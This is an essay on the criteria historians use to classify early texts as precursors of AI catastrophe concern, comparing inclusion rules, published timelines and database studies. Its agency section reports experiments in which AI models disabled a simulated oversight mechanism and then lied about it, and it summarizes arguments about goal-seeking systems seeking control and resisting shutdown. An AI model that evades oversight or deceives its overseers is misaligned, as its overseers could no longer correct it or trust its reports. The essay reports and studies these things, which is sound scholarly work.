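# Criteria for classifying historical texts as precursors of AI catastrophe concern

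## What is being counted and why a rule is needed

Concern about AI catastrophe is the worry that artificial intelligence could do harm on the scale of a civilization or the human species. It has had its own research literature since about 2008. People who write the history of that literature look for precursors, which are earlier texts that express the same concern, whether or not anyone in the later literature had read them. Whether they find a few scattered remarks or a tradition going back to the 1860s depends a good deal on what they count.

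Two papers show why precursors are hard to classify. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; most later writers date it to 1965) describes a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual task, but opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one soon. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) examines whether a computer fault, such as the single failed chip behind two false missile alerts in June 1980, could start a nuclear war. But the computers that could cause this catastrophe relay messages and process radar data, and AI comes up in passing as one more kind of software without common sense.

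Whether Good and Borning belong in the same history depends on the inclusion rule, the condition a text must meet to count as a precursor. A historian of the idea of superintelligence will include Good and leave out Borning. A historian of the fear that reliance on computers could end civilization has more reason to include Borning than Good. Both historians have read the texts correctly but apply different rules, which causes problems when they don't state them.

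### The claim that early writing was sparse

Someone once posed the sparseness claim as a question on LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the discussion of AI risk. The questioner found it noteworthy that the AI pioneers of the 1940s to the 1980s seemed to care so little about the dangers, and saw no obvious reason why nobody had written a book like Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in the 1950s. The questioner offered three guesses. The pioneers may have cared and published extensively, and the questioner didn't know the history well enough. They may have known that powerful AI was still a long way off, whatever they told the public. Or the risks may be so counter-intuitive that it took another sixty years of thought to see them.

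Several people answered with texts. One named Alan Turing, Good, Marvin Minsky and Norbert Wiener from memory, but admitted having no quotations at hand and not having read the Wiener book that seemed most relevant. Another quoted a passage where Turing expected thinking machines to take control at some stage, along with Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine. The quotation from Good stopped just before the part that reads most like a warning, his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Someone else cited Stanisław Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959), in which a character predicts two electronic strategists, one on each side of the ocean, whose demands for expansion make parliaments pointless.

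Other replies accepted that the record is thin and tried to explain why. One person suggested that early researchers pictured a machine that takes orders the way a human assistant does, so they overlooked how hard it is to get a machine to do what people mean. Another recalled the friendly robots of the period's science fiction. A third pointed out that unplugging the machine must have looked like an adequate answer before computers were widely networked.

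The most useful reply disputed the premise. Its writer guessed that about the same percentage of publishing on machine intelligence dealt with risk then as now, and that the visible difference comes from a thousandfold growth in writing about AI of every kind. If one text in a hundred dealt with risk in both periods, a literature of 1,000 texts would contain 10 about risk, and a literature of a million would contain 10,000. Someone comparing those totals would conclude that almost no one wrote about risk in the early period, even though the share was the same.

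The guess came without a count, so it is weak evidence of the actual share, but it does show that "sparse" means little without a denominator. The numerator is harder to settle, and nobody in the discussion said what a text must contain to count as writing on risk. Lem's strategists were counted without argument, though they are speculation by characters in a detective novel. The same people could have arrived at very different shares with the same books in front of them. The share for the 1980s would have risen sharply if somebody had proposed Borning's paper and the rest of that decade's literature on computers and accidental war, and dropped to almost nothing if somebody had insisted on works that resemble *Superintelligence*.

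### Why the line falls at 2008

The 2008 date comes from two publications that year. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press, included AI with asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war as a danger for scholars to study. In its chapter on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a powerful optimizing system could destroy humanity without malice, because its makers had failed to specify what they wanted. In "The Basic AI Drives", Steve Omohundro argued that capable goal-seeking systems of many designs would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless their designers took care to prevent it.

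Few would dispute that these two works are about AI catastrophe, and later researchers have built on both, which makes 2008 a convenient cutoff for precursors. The ideas are older than that; Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both been publishing on the subject since the start of the decade. The cutoff marks the point after which a reader can identify the literature by its own citations, instead of having to decide text by text what belongs. Moving it to 2001 would take a few items off the list of precursors, but somebody would still have to decide which texts from the 1960s and the 1980s belong on it.

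### Inclusion rules as definitions

Political scientists met this problem when they began comparing governments worldwide and found that vocabulary made for Western states fitted the new cases badly. Later work in the field starts from Sartori's analysis in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). He distinguished a word's extension, the class of things it applies to, from its intension, the properties that determine what it applies to. Adding a property usually shrinks the class, and removing one usually enlarges it. Collier and Gerring (2009), in *Concepts and Method in Social Science*, describe this as an inverse relationship between intension and extension.

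The class of precursors also shrinks as its definition gains properties. Texts about a machine that causes a catastrophe form a large class. The class is smaller if the machine must cause the catastrophe by its own choice, and smaller still if it must also be cleverer than the people in charge of it. Sartori called adding and removing such properties descending and climbing a ladder of abstraction, and he did not object to climbing it. A broad concept can be precise as long as the few properties left in it are precise.

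Sartori objected to conceptual stretching, in which a scholar widens a category by leaving its defining properties vague. His example was "group", which political theorists had used so broadly that no researcher could expect to find something that was not a group. Researchers could therefore no longer use the theory to decide what to look for. "Early concern about AI" can be stretched in the same way. If every uneasy sentence about machinery qualifies, the record is long and unbroken, but its length and continuity are no longer findings. Sartori required, at a minimum, that anyone using a concept be able to say what falls outside it. He also insisted that definition come before measurement: "We cannot measure unless we know first what it is that we are measuring." That requirement applies directly to the forum's argument about percentages.

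Five candidate rules cover most of what people seem to have in mind when they call a text a precursor:

- Agency rule: count a text only if the machine in it pursues ends through its own choice of actions.
- Superiority rule: count a text only if the machine outmatches the people meant to supervise it.
- Intelligence rule: count a text only if machine intelligence is its explicit subject and the source of the danger.
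- Harm rule: count a text only if the harm it describes could reach civilization or the species.
- Transmission rule: count a text only if later writers on AI catastrophe demonstrably read or cited it.

Requiring a text to meet all of these criteria, though cautious, would settle by definition some questions that research should answer. Sartori preferred minimal definitions, which, as Collier and Gerring explain, keep only the core attributes of a thing and leave its accompanying properties for research to discover. A historian who admits only texts about superhuman machines cannot report as a discovery that early writers were afraid of superhuman machines, because the rule already guaranteed that result.

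A second decision concerns how several conditions combine. The older approach, which *Social Science Concepts and Measurement* traces to Aristotle, defines a thing by conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, so that a case which fails one of them is out. The alternative is family resemblance, Wittgenstein's idea that the members of a family may share no single trait and still be recognizable as a family because each has enough of the typical ones. Goertz and Mahoney (2004), in *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*, turn "enough" into a rule that *m* of *n* characteristics must be present, and give a formula for it:

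Y = min(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ, 1)

Each X is the score for one characteristic, and Y is the case's degree of membership, where 1 is full membership. Each characteristic present scores 0.5 if two are required for full membership, or a third if three are.

If the four characteristics are agency, superiority, intelligence and harm, a story in which a machine chooses its own course and ruins a civilization has agency and harm. It lacks the other two if the machine's keepers could have outwitted it and the author takes no interest in its mind. A rule that requires all four characteristics excludes this story. An "any two" rule counts each characteristic as 0.5, so the story reaches the required score of 1 and is included. An "any three" rule counts each as one third, so the story scores only two thirds and is excluded.

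Family resemblance is in some respects a tolerant and sensible choice for an untidy body of writing, but it has two consequences that matter for a historical record. The first is that Sartori's inverse relationship can reverse. If a text must meet every condition, adding a fifth can only shorten the list, but if any two are enough, adding a fifth can only lengthen it, because texts then have one more way to reach two. Someone who adds conditions to make the test more rigorous may therefore be loosening it.

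Texts that qualify under an "any two of four" rule may also have none of the four characteristics in common. One text can qualify through agency and superiority, and another through intelligence and harm. A chronological list would still present them as successive stages of a single concern. Requiring three of the four removes this problem, because any two qualifying texts must then share at least two characteristics.

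Even a single, clearly worded rule leaves borderline cases. John von Neumann observed in 1949 that above a certain level of complexity, automata could produce other automata more complex and capable than themselves. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, judged that von Neumann had come very close to stating the idea of an intelligence explosion. Because it is unclear whether "very close" should count, each rule has a strict reading and a lenient one, and borderline texts pass only under the lenient one.

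### Size and continuity

The historical record is sparse or plentiful according to its size, which is the number of texts on a fixed list that pass a rule. A long novel and a two-page essay each count as one text. The record's continuity has two measures, the longest gap in years between successive passing texts and the citation links among those texts.

If three texts from 1863, 1909 and 1920 all pass, the longest gap between consecutive texts is 46 years. A stricter rule that removes the 1909 text lengthens that gap to 57 years, as one would expect. But if the stricter rule removes the 1863 text instead, the longest gap falls to 11 years, and the record looks far more continuous because it has lost its oldest text. The longest gap is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the earliest passing text.

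Citation links can show that one author knew of another's work, which publication dates alone cannot. Two authors can publish a year apart and know nothing of each other, and an author can cite a much older text, as Turing did in 1951 when he pointed his audience to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, a novel of 1872. Short gaps between texts without citation links suggest that people kept arriving at a similar worry independently, while long gaps with links suggest that a few readers kept an old idea in circulation.

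### The test set

To compare rules fairly, one has to apply all of them to the same texts. The test set has 24, in order of date:

- Butler 1863, Forster 1909, Čapek 1920, Williamson 1947
- Turing 1951, Wiener 1960, Good 1965, Jones 1966, Good 1970
- Lukasiewicz 1974, Weizenbaum 1976, Fredkin in McCorduck 1979, Bainbridge 1983, Perrow 1984, Parnas 1985, Borning 1987, Moravec 1988
- Leveson and Turner 1993, Vinge 1993, Joy 2000, Yudkowsky 2001, Bostrom 2002, Bostrom 2003, Posner 2004

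The selection deliberately favours hard cases, because a list of only undisputed precursors would satisfy almost any rule and so could not show how the rules differ. It includes fiction, engineering papers, predictions by AI researchers and studies of industrial accidents. Several entries concern unreliable automation, meaning automated systems that cause harm through error, malfunction or poor design without pursuing goals of their own.

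The 24 texts are not a random sample, so their number does not estimate how much people wrote. If twelve of them passed some rule, it would not follow that half of all early writing on dangerous machines would pass it too. The gaps between dates also depend on which texts were included. With all 24, the longest gap is the 46 years between Butler and Forster, the next is the 27 years between Čapek and Williamson, and no gap after 1947 exceeds nine years. Eight of the texts fall between 1974 and 1988, partly because of the decision to include so much on unreliable automation. The early gaps depend on just four texts, so adding one more could change them a great deal. For example, a text from 1935 would cut the 27-year gap after Čapek to 15 years.

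## Which rules existing lists and bibliographies use

Anyone who compiles a list of early writing on AI risk applies an inclusion rule, even an unwritten one. Four published histories are short enough to compare text by text, and their compilers' choices usually reveal the rule. Other researchers have searched databases of academic publications instead. Their criteria are more explicit, but their methods suit recent literature much better than old texts.

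### Four histories

Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), has the clearest rule of the four. He lists "significant novel ideas and arguments related to AI as a potential catastrophic risk". He excludes texts that discuss only whether AI is possible, such as Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", or only when it will arrive. The timeline has 13 dated entries, from Butler in 1863 to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993. Each entry opens with the idea he credits to that year.

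The most important word in Muehlhauser's rule is "novel". When a reader suggested adding the film *The Terminator* (1984) because most people think of it when AI risk comes up, Muehlhauser asked what new ideas it had contributed. The reader doubted that there were any, and Muehlhauser replied that this was why he had left it out. The same rule explains why Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine appears only as a cross-reference. Good had already described machines designing ever better machines in 1959, so the entry goes to that earlier text.

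A novelty rule admits only the first statement of each idea, so it gives a poor picture of how much people wrote. The timeline looks the same whether ten people repeated a warning or nobody did. This works against one of Muehlhauser's reasons for compiling it. He told a sceptical commenter that the history could help people estimate how often others reach conclusions about AI risk independently, but a novelty rule leaves out everyone who independently reaches a conclusion after the first person. He did make at least one exception, since the 1966 entry includes both D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* and a non-fiction book by Cade that he said argued the same thing.

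Muehlhauser stopped at 1993 because interest grew after that and new ideas came faster. The 1990s are also hard to cover because much of the discussion took place on the extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists that started in 1991. He reports that its subscribers had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private, so compilers cannot use those messages, whatever their inclusion rule.

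The *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology that continues into the 2020s, has a broader rule. Its compilers tried to include important fiction and scientific speculation "related to AI" before 2000, as comprehensively as they could. The rule doesn't require a work to discuss danger, so it covers Turing's 1950 paper and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), whose vision of the future the compilers call utopian. They also interpret AI very loosely. The earliest entries are the golem of Chełm, an artificial servant in a story that they date to about 1630–1650, and *Frankenstein* (1818). They include the golem even though its entry quotes a description of golems as not intelligent.

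From 2000 onward, the compilers were more selective, including only commentary that was notable or that changed the conversation in particular communities. The chronology has 23 works from before 2000 and only six from 2000 to 2007, along with seven rows for organizations, events and a blog. A plot of the works by decade would partly reflect this change of rule.

Burden and colleagues' *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023) is a history of what they call AI existential safety, the effort to keep AI from doing harm at least comparable in moral weight to human extinction. They don't say which texts count as part of it, but the chapter's structure gives a good indication. A single sentence mentions *Frankenstein*, Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics and Butler as expressions of an old fear that people's creations will turn on them. The main account starts with Turing's 1950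 paper, which they quote only for its defence of conjecture as an aid to research. It continues with Good, the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz and Vinge, who all wrote about machines that surpass human intelligence. It also covers Kurzweil's optimism and the doubts Martin Rees expressed in *Our Final Century*. The chapter seems to include texts because they contributed to concepts that later researchers formalized, so its rule is closer to one about influence than one about warnings.

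The shortest history is a paragraph in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies risks from AI by who is accountable for them. *TASRA* says that fiction writers "such as" Butler and Čapek recognized the risk first, that Turing and Wiener later gave warnings, and that Good pointed out the added threat of self-improving machines. The next work it cites is Bill Hibbard's, from 2001. Its rule appears to be that the text warned of danger to humanity from advanced AI, though with so few examples it is hard to be sure. Because it says "such as", it also does not claim that nothing happened in the 35 years between Good and Hibbard.

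### Where the four overlap

The table covers texts up to 1993, where Muehlhauser's timeline ends.

| Text | Muehlhauser | *Timeline of AI safety* | Burden and colleagues | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler 1863 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Good 1965 | cross-reference only | yes | yes | yes |
| Čapek 1920 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Lukasiewicz 1974 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Vinge 1993 | yes | yes | yes | no |
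| Turing 1950 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Turing 1951 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Wiener 1960 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Found only here | Good 1959, 1970 and 1982 | the golem, Fredkin 1979, *The Terminator* 1984, Asimov 1985, Waldrop 1987 | Ulam 1958, on von Neumann | a second Turing item from 1951 |

Butler's essay is the only text that gets more than a cross-reference in all four histories. Good's 1965 paper is also in all four if a cross-reference counts as inclusion.

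All four histories mention Turing. Two list his 1950 paper, in which he argues that machines might think, and the other two list work from 1951, when he predicted that machines would take control. Comparing the histories by author would therefore show complete agreement about Turing, even though the compilers disagree about which of his texts belong.

The *Timeline of AI safety* draws on Muehlhauser's chronology, so the two longer chronologies are not independent. The *Timeline* quotes Muehlhauser word for word to describe *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 novel about an intelligent computer worm, and uses the same footnote to support its entries for Butler, von Neumann, *Colossus*, Lukasiewicz and Cade's book. If both chronologies include one of these texts, that is only weak evidence that two people judged it important. Matching entries by surname would also count Cade's book twice, because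 the *Timeline* gives the author's name as Cecil Maxwell, with much of the same quotation.

Critch and Russell cite Wiener's 1960 article, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", for the difficulty of making sure that the purpose people put into a machine is the one they actually want. Muehlhauser's novelty rule could explain why he left it out, since he credits a similar idea to Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands". But his entry for that story cross-references seven later works, including fiction by Asimov and an essay by Marvin Minsky, and nothing by Wiener, so the omission looks more like an oversight than a judgement.

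The reasons given for including Wiener's article in the *Timeline of AI safety* support the same conclusion. Jonah Sinick noticed in 2013 how much the article resembled Yudkowsky's thinking, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell cited it in 2016. Both came after Muehlhauser had published his timeline. The article may well have become a standard precursor only in those years, half a century after Wiener wrote it.

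These choices strongly affect how continuous the record looks. The longest gap after 1950 is eight years in Muehlhauser's timeline (1951 to 1959), ten in the *Timeline of AI safety* (1950 to 1960), 19 in the chapter by Burden and colleagues (1974 to 1993), and 35 in Critch and Russell's paragraph (1966 to 2001). The 35-year gap reflects the paragraph's brevity more than a lack of works from the period, since the *Timeline of AI safety* has 12 in the same interval.

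Eight of the 24 texts in the test set are in none of the four histories. One is E. M. Forster's 1909 story and another is Bostrom's 2002 paper, which appeared too late for Muehlhauser. The other six, by Weizenbaum, Bainbridge, Perrow, Parnas, Borning, and Leveson and Turner, deal with computers, automation and accidents. Although the histories differ, their compilers all drew on similar writing about artificial beings and thinking machines, and none included the literature on unreliable automation.

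### What the database studies counted

The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) is a bibliography based at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues explain how they built it in *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (2024, first published in 2020). They searched Scopus, a database mainly of journal articles, for 29 terms such as "existential risk", "doomsday" and "survival of humanity". Volunteers then read titles and abstracts in random order and marked each publication as relevant or irrelevant.

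To count as relevant, a publication had to deal explicitly with a risk of at least about 10 million deaths, or of human extinction or the collapse of civilization. By 31 August 2018 the database held 12,635 publications. Fifty-one people had assessed 10,001 of them, and 2,313 of those (23%) had been marked as relevant by at least one person.

CSER's published criteria for assessors also exclude publications about artistic, fictional or religious works, and presumably the works themselves. Whether they would exclude Butler's essay depends on whether it counts as fiction. Critch and Russell classify it as fiction, while the *Timeline of AI safety* lists it as a publication and has a separate label for fiction.

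TERRA's criteria also divide technological dangers into categories. Superintelligence goes under "artificial intelligence", the collapse of systems that civilization depends on, such as the electricity grid, goes under "system failure", and nuclear weapons go under "war or terrorism". Borning's paper on computer faults and nuclear war fits the last two categories better than the first. Someone who used TERRA to count early publications on AI would therefore be applying something close to the intelligence rule without having chosen it.

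Shackelford and colleagues chart their results by year from 1978 to 2017, but only for all risks combined. They count publications on AI separately, but not by year, so the paper gives no figure for AI before 2008. Eleven of the 24 texts in the test set predate 1978.

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, used a larger database and a much narrower search. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped the documents by how many references they shared, discarded those with too few links to the rest, and removed groups that used the terms in another sense, such as to describe a patient's illness. That left 1,105 documents in ten groups. AI was the subject of the most papers, followed closely by climate change.

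The number of documents rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Jehn and colleagues don't give a total for the years before 2008, but if no year before 2010 exceeded the 2010 figure, the six years from 2002 to 2007 contributed at most about 60 documents on all risks combined.

The AI cluster groups papers by shared references, not by whether they warn of danger, so it also contains papers arguing that the danger is overstated and papers on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. A historian who counted only this cluster would miss Bostrom's 2002 paper, which is in the test set but belongs to the "Foundations" cluster.

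In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) included only peer-reviewed articles. On 27 September 2024, they searched Scopus and Web of Science for articles that either combined "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction" with "artificial intelligence" or "AI", or used a phrase such as "uncontrollable AI" or "rogue AI". Articles also had to be in English and mainly about existential risk, particularly the role of AI.

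The search returned 233 articles, of which 45 were duplicates. Screening the abstracts reduced the remaining 188 to 110, and reading those in full reduced them to 81. Bareis and colleagues set no earliest year, but they don't divide these figures by date, so the figures don't show what years the 81 articles span or how many were published before 2008. They included only peer-reviewed work because they wanted to examine the quality of academic argument. The same rule would severely restrict a history, because blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, as they note, and much of the early record consists of lectures, essays and novels.

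*Solving the Right Problem*, a systematic review in progress by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, covers threat models, meaning accounts of the steps by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A document qualifies if it proposes or substantially develops a threat model or a scheme for classifying threat models. Documents don't qualify if they only cite other people's threat models, or if they take a threat model for granted and discuss only how to reduce the risk.

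Like Muehlhauser's, this rule excludes repetition, but it requires a mechanism as well as an idea. Good's 1970 paper would probably pass, because it describes step by step how a machine could stop people from switching it off. Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control might not, because he said little about how they would do it. The organizers took their first documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. They also accept book chapters and blog posts if they have an identifiable author and a stable online address.

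### How far assessors agree

Written criteria don't guarantee that two people will classify a text in the same way. Shackelford and colleagues could test this on the 5,961 publications that at least two people had assessed. Average agreement was 87%, which sounds reassuring, but most of it comes from easy cases. Everyone who assessed them marked 4,239 of the publications as irrelevant. On the other 1,722, which at least one person considered relevant, agreement averaged only 56%, and an even split would have scored 50%. The overall figure combines the two groups:

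(4,239 × 100% + 1,722 × 56%) ÷ 5,961 ≈ 87%

Roughly as many people thought a publication relevant as thought it wasn't. Only 628 publications got two or more votes in favour, so requiring two votes instead of one would shorten the list by almost two thirds without changing the written rule. For a borderline precursor, the number of people who have to agree may matter as much as the wording of the criteria.

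Agreement among assessors averaged 56%. It was significantly higher for publications on AI and highest for biotechnology, at 74%, but not significantly different from the average for "system failure" and "war or terrorism". This suggests people will argue more about texts like Borning's than about texts like Good's. The evidence is limited because the volunteers were not a random sample and mostly read modern academic writing, and nobody has run the same test on Victorian essays and Cold War novels.

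CSER later reported that volunteers could be "too permissive", especially at first, because they were reluctant to exclude something that another person might find relevant. Its researchers clarified the criteria and removed some of the false positives by hand. The problem was partly due to the instructions, as Shackelford and colleagues had asked volunteers to lean towards inclusion when they were ambivalent. The organizers of the threat-models project give contributors similar advice but then screen every suggestion themselves. Leniency at the first stage is reasonable if somebody stricter checks the results, but otherwise it inflates the final count.

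Abstracts can also make a publication look more relevant than it is. Bareis and colleagues read in full the 110 articles that had seemed relevant from their abstracts, with at least two reviewers for each, and rejected another 29, about a quarter. Compilers who know an old text only from a famous quotation probably face a similar problem.

### Why keyword searches miss old texts

The vocabulary of AI catastrophe is much newer than the ideas. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002, and "global catastrophic risk" came into use with the 2008 book. Of the 24 texts in the test set, 21 predate 2002, so the search by Jehn and colleagues could have found them only by accident. Every part of the search by Bareis and colleagues requires "artificial intelligence" or "AI", a name for the field that dates from the mid-1950s, after the five oldest texts in the set.

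TERRA's search is a fairer test, because "doomsday", "human survival" and several of its other phrases were in use long before the field existed. Yet none of the passages Muehlhauser quotes, from eight authors writing between 1863 and 1993, contains any of the 29 search terms. For example, Good wrote of the "extermination of the human race" in 1959 and Lukasiewicz of "the survival of man" in 1974, while the corresponding search terms are "human extinction" and "survival of humanity". Vinge's essay does contain a match outside the passage Muehlhauser quotes, in a line about the physical extinction of the human race that Burden and colleagues quote.

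Muehlhauser uses the modern phrases in the headings of his entries. He describes both Butler and Čapek as dealing with "existential risk", and says the roboticist Hans Moravec warned of an "existential threat" in 1988. A keyword search would find his timeline by matching wording from 2012.

Shackelford and colleagues could miss a text that uses the right words, because they searched only titles, abstracts, keywords and references. Their search would not find a warning halfway through an old book, and the book might not be in Scopus at all. They acknowledge that Scopus omits many books on existential risk, such as Rees's *Our Final Century*.

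Jehn and colleagues' grouping method is another obstacle. They discarded documents that shared hardly any references with the others, and a lecture from 1951 can share very few with papers from the 2010s. They checked the completely unconnected documents by hand and restored a few, but only documents that already contained one of the two phrases were eligible.

Shackelford and colleagues trained a program to predict which publications were relevant. At its most inclusive setting, its recall (the share of relevant publications it found) was about 96%. But they measured recall on a sample of publications that the keyword search had already returned, so relevant texts without the keywords could not count as missed.

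Jehn and colleagues say that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger than the literature that uses the two terms. Their figures are good evidence that research using those terms has grown quickly since 2010. A low count before 2008 would mostly reflect how new the terms were, so it wouldn't show that hardly anyone worried about AI then.

A historian could search for older expressions instead, such as "ultraintelligent machine" or "the machines to take control". But those expressions come from well-known texts, so the search would favour texts that resemble them. The threat-models project asks researchers to name documents its search has missed, which avoids the vocabulary problem but finds only texts that somebody in the field remembers. Most people in the field will have learned about the early ones from lists like the four above.

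## Rule 1: the machine acts on its own

The agency rule admits only texts in which the machine chooses its own actions. It probably comes closest to what most people mean by AI catastrophe, but it works poorly on the oldest text in the test set.

### Why agency might be the defining feature

The failed chip that Borning described could have helped start a nuclear war, but it did not hinder the engineers who looked for it, and replacing it ended the danger from that fault. A system that pursues a goal is a different kind of hazard, because anyone who tries to correct it becomes an obstacle to the goal, and the system may find a way around them. Supporters of the agency rule can argue that the literature since 2008 is about this difference, and that a history covering both kinds of hazard has no single subject.

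The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He reasons that brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as people do would surpass them, since it could copy itself and pool what the copies learned. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so in principle they could build a superintelligent system that pursues them. Bengio concludes that such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included human well-being.

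That last step depends on agency. Being able to understand and control its surroundings will usually help a system reach its goal, whatever the goal is, so the system can end up seeking control that nobody told it to seek. Bengio therefore thinks the safest AI would have no agency. In a summary of his argument, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* contrasts AI with toasters and calculators, which people use to accomplish their own goals, whereas they often give an AI system a goal and leave it to work out the solution.

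Official definitions of "loss of control" are less consistent about agency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes one from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Read literally, this definition doesn't require the system to choose anything. But the report's explanation of how loss of control could happen does involve agency, since a system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. A footnote limits the discussion to "active" loss of control, excluding the "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system working against them.

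*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both active and passive loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists power-seeking and resistance to goal modification only as possible sources of that risk. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), most discussion is still about takeover by capable, misaligned systems, and much of it leaves control undefined. The agency rule therefore fits the field's main concern today but excludes passive loss of control, which some people in the field now count.

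### Three grades of agency

Writers use "autonomous" for machines that differ a great deal, so it helps to separate three grades of agency:

- Unattended operation: the machine runs without an operator.
- Choice of means: the machine works out for itself how to reach an end that people have set.
- Choice of ends: the machine forms ends of its own or changes the ones it was given.

An automatic warning system that processes radar data overnight runs unattended but does not choose its means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which AI models did. Researchers told the models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

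A machine's choice of ends can be quite mundane. In another experiment in the same report, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had acquired an end that nobody meant to give it.

"Ends" here means final ends, the ones that subgoals serve. Bengio points out that a system has to work out how to achieve the goals people give it, which amounts to forming its own subgoals. If subgoals counted as ends, every system that chose its means would also choose its ends.

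As worded, the agency rule requires at least choice of means, so a text that only hints at it is a borderline case.

### Williamson's humanoids and Čapek's robots

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is the clearest case of a machine choosing its own means. Its humanoids are robots with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over large parts of the world to make people happy. They never turn against the purpose people gave them, but they carry out the directive so thoroughly that people lose their freedom. Bengio gives a similar example, in which people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus to reduce the population, because humans are the main obstacle.

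If the rule required a machine to choose its own ends, it would exclude Williamson and probably also Wiener's 1960 article on the purposes people put into machines. The remaining texts would mostly be about robot rebellions, although much of the later literature is about systems that pursue the wrong goal because people specified it badly. This is the best reason to require only that the machine choose its means.

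The robots in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* choose their own ends, but only after people alter them. In the 1923 English version, the factory's manager, Domin, explains that a young engineer designed the robots by leaving out everything that doesn't contribute to work. He says a working machine must not play the piano or feel happy. The robots are highly intelligent but, according to the play's synopsis, have no desires or feelings.

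Domin's wife, Helena, wants the robots to be more like human beings, so the head of the physiological department secretly changes the formula. He partly humanizes only a few hundred, but these supply the leaders of a worldwide revolt. The revolt succeeds easily because people have been using robots as soldiers and robots far outnumber people. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he is a worker.

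Whether these robots are machines is less clear. In a 1935 newspaper column, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), Čapek protested that they "were not mechanisms". He had imagined them as products of chemistry, made from an organic substance unlike the one in living cells. But Domin sells them by the thousand and compares making them to making a gasoline motor. It seems reasonable to call anything people manufacture to do work a machine, whatever it is made of. By that definition, *R.U.R.* satisfies Rule 1 under both readings.

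The golem of Chełm and Frankenstein's creature are not in the test set, but they show how early a text can qualify under a loose reading of the rule. The *Timeline of AI safety* quotes a description of golems as carrying out instructions literally and, in many depictions, obeying perfectly, which is only unattended operation. The golem of Chełm becomes enormous and uncooperative, and in one version its maker, a rabbi, tricks it into deactivation. It passes only under a lenient reading, because its refusal to cooperate hints at a will, but it isn't trying to achieve anything in particular and kills the rabbi by crumbling on top of him.

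Frankenstein's creature clearly chooses his own ends, including revenge, but he doesn't count as a machine under the definition that includes Čapek's robots, because nobody manufactured him to do work. Admitting both would move the start of the record from 1863 back to about 1630–1650 and leave a gap of at least 168 years before *Frankenstein* in 1818. The longest gap in the full test set is 46 years.

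### Butler's evolving machines

Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter in the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, under the name Cellarius. He describes machines as a new kingdom of life developing far faster than plants and animals, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He writes that people keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", and expects this power to be to them what intellect has been to humanity. He predicts that people will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

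Butler's machines do very little, although "self-acting" suggests agency. He imagines them as perpetually calm, with no wants or ambition. People feed them, repair them and build their successors out of self-interest. The machines gain supremacy because more people every day devote their lives to tending them, and no machine in the letter makes a plan or works against anyone. Butler ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already enslaved and have accepted it. His scenario is closer to passive loss of control than to active loss of control.

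The letter therefore fails the rule on the strict reading. It passes on the lenient one, because Butler says that machines will rule and will probably treat people kindly, which implies that the machines have some choice. The strict result is awkward, since all four published histories include the letter. Their compilers either don't use the agency rule or read more agency into the letter than it contains. The *Timeline of AI safety* may be an example of the latter, since it describes Butler as predicting that "intelligent machines" will supplant humans.

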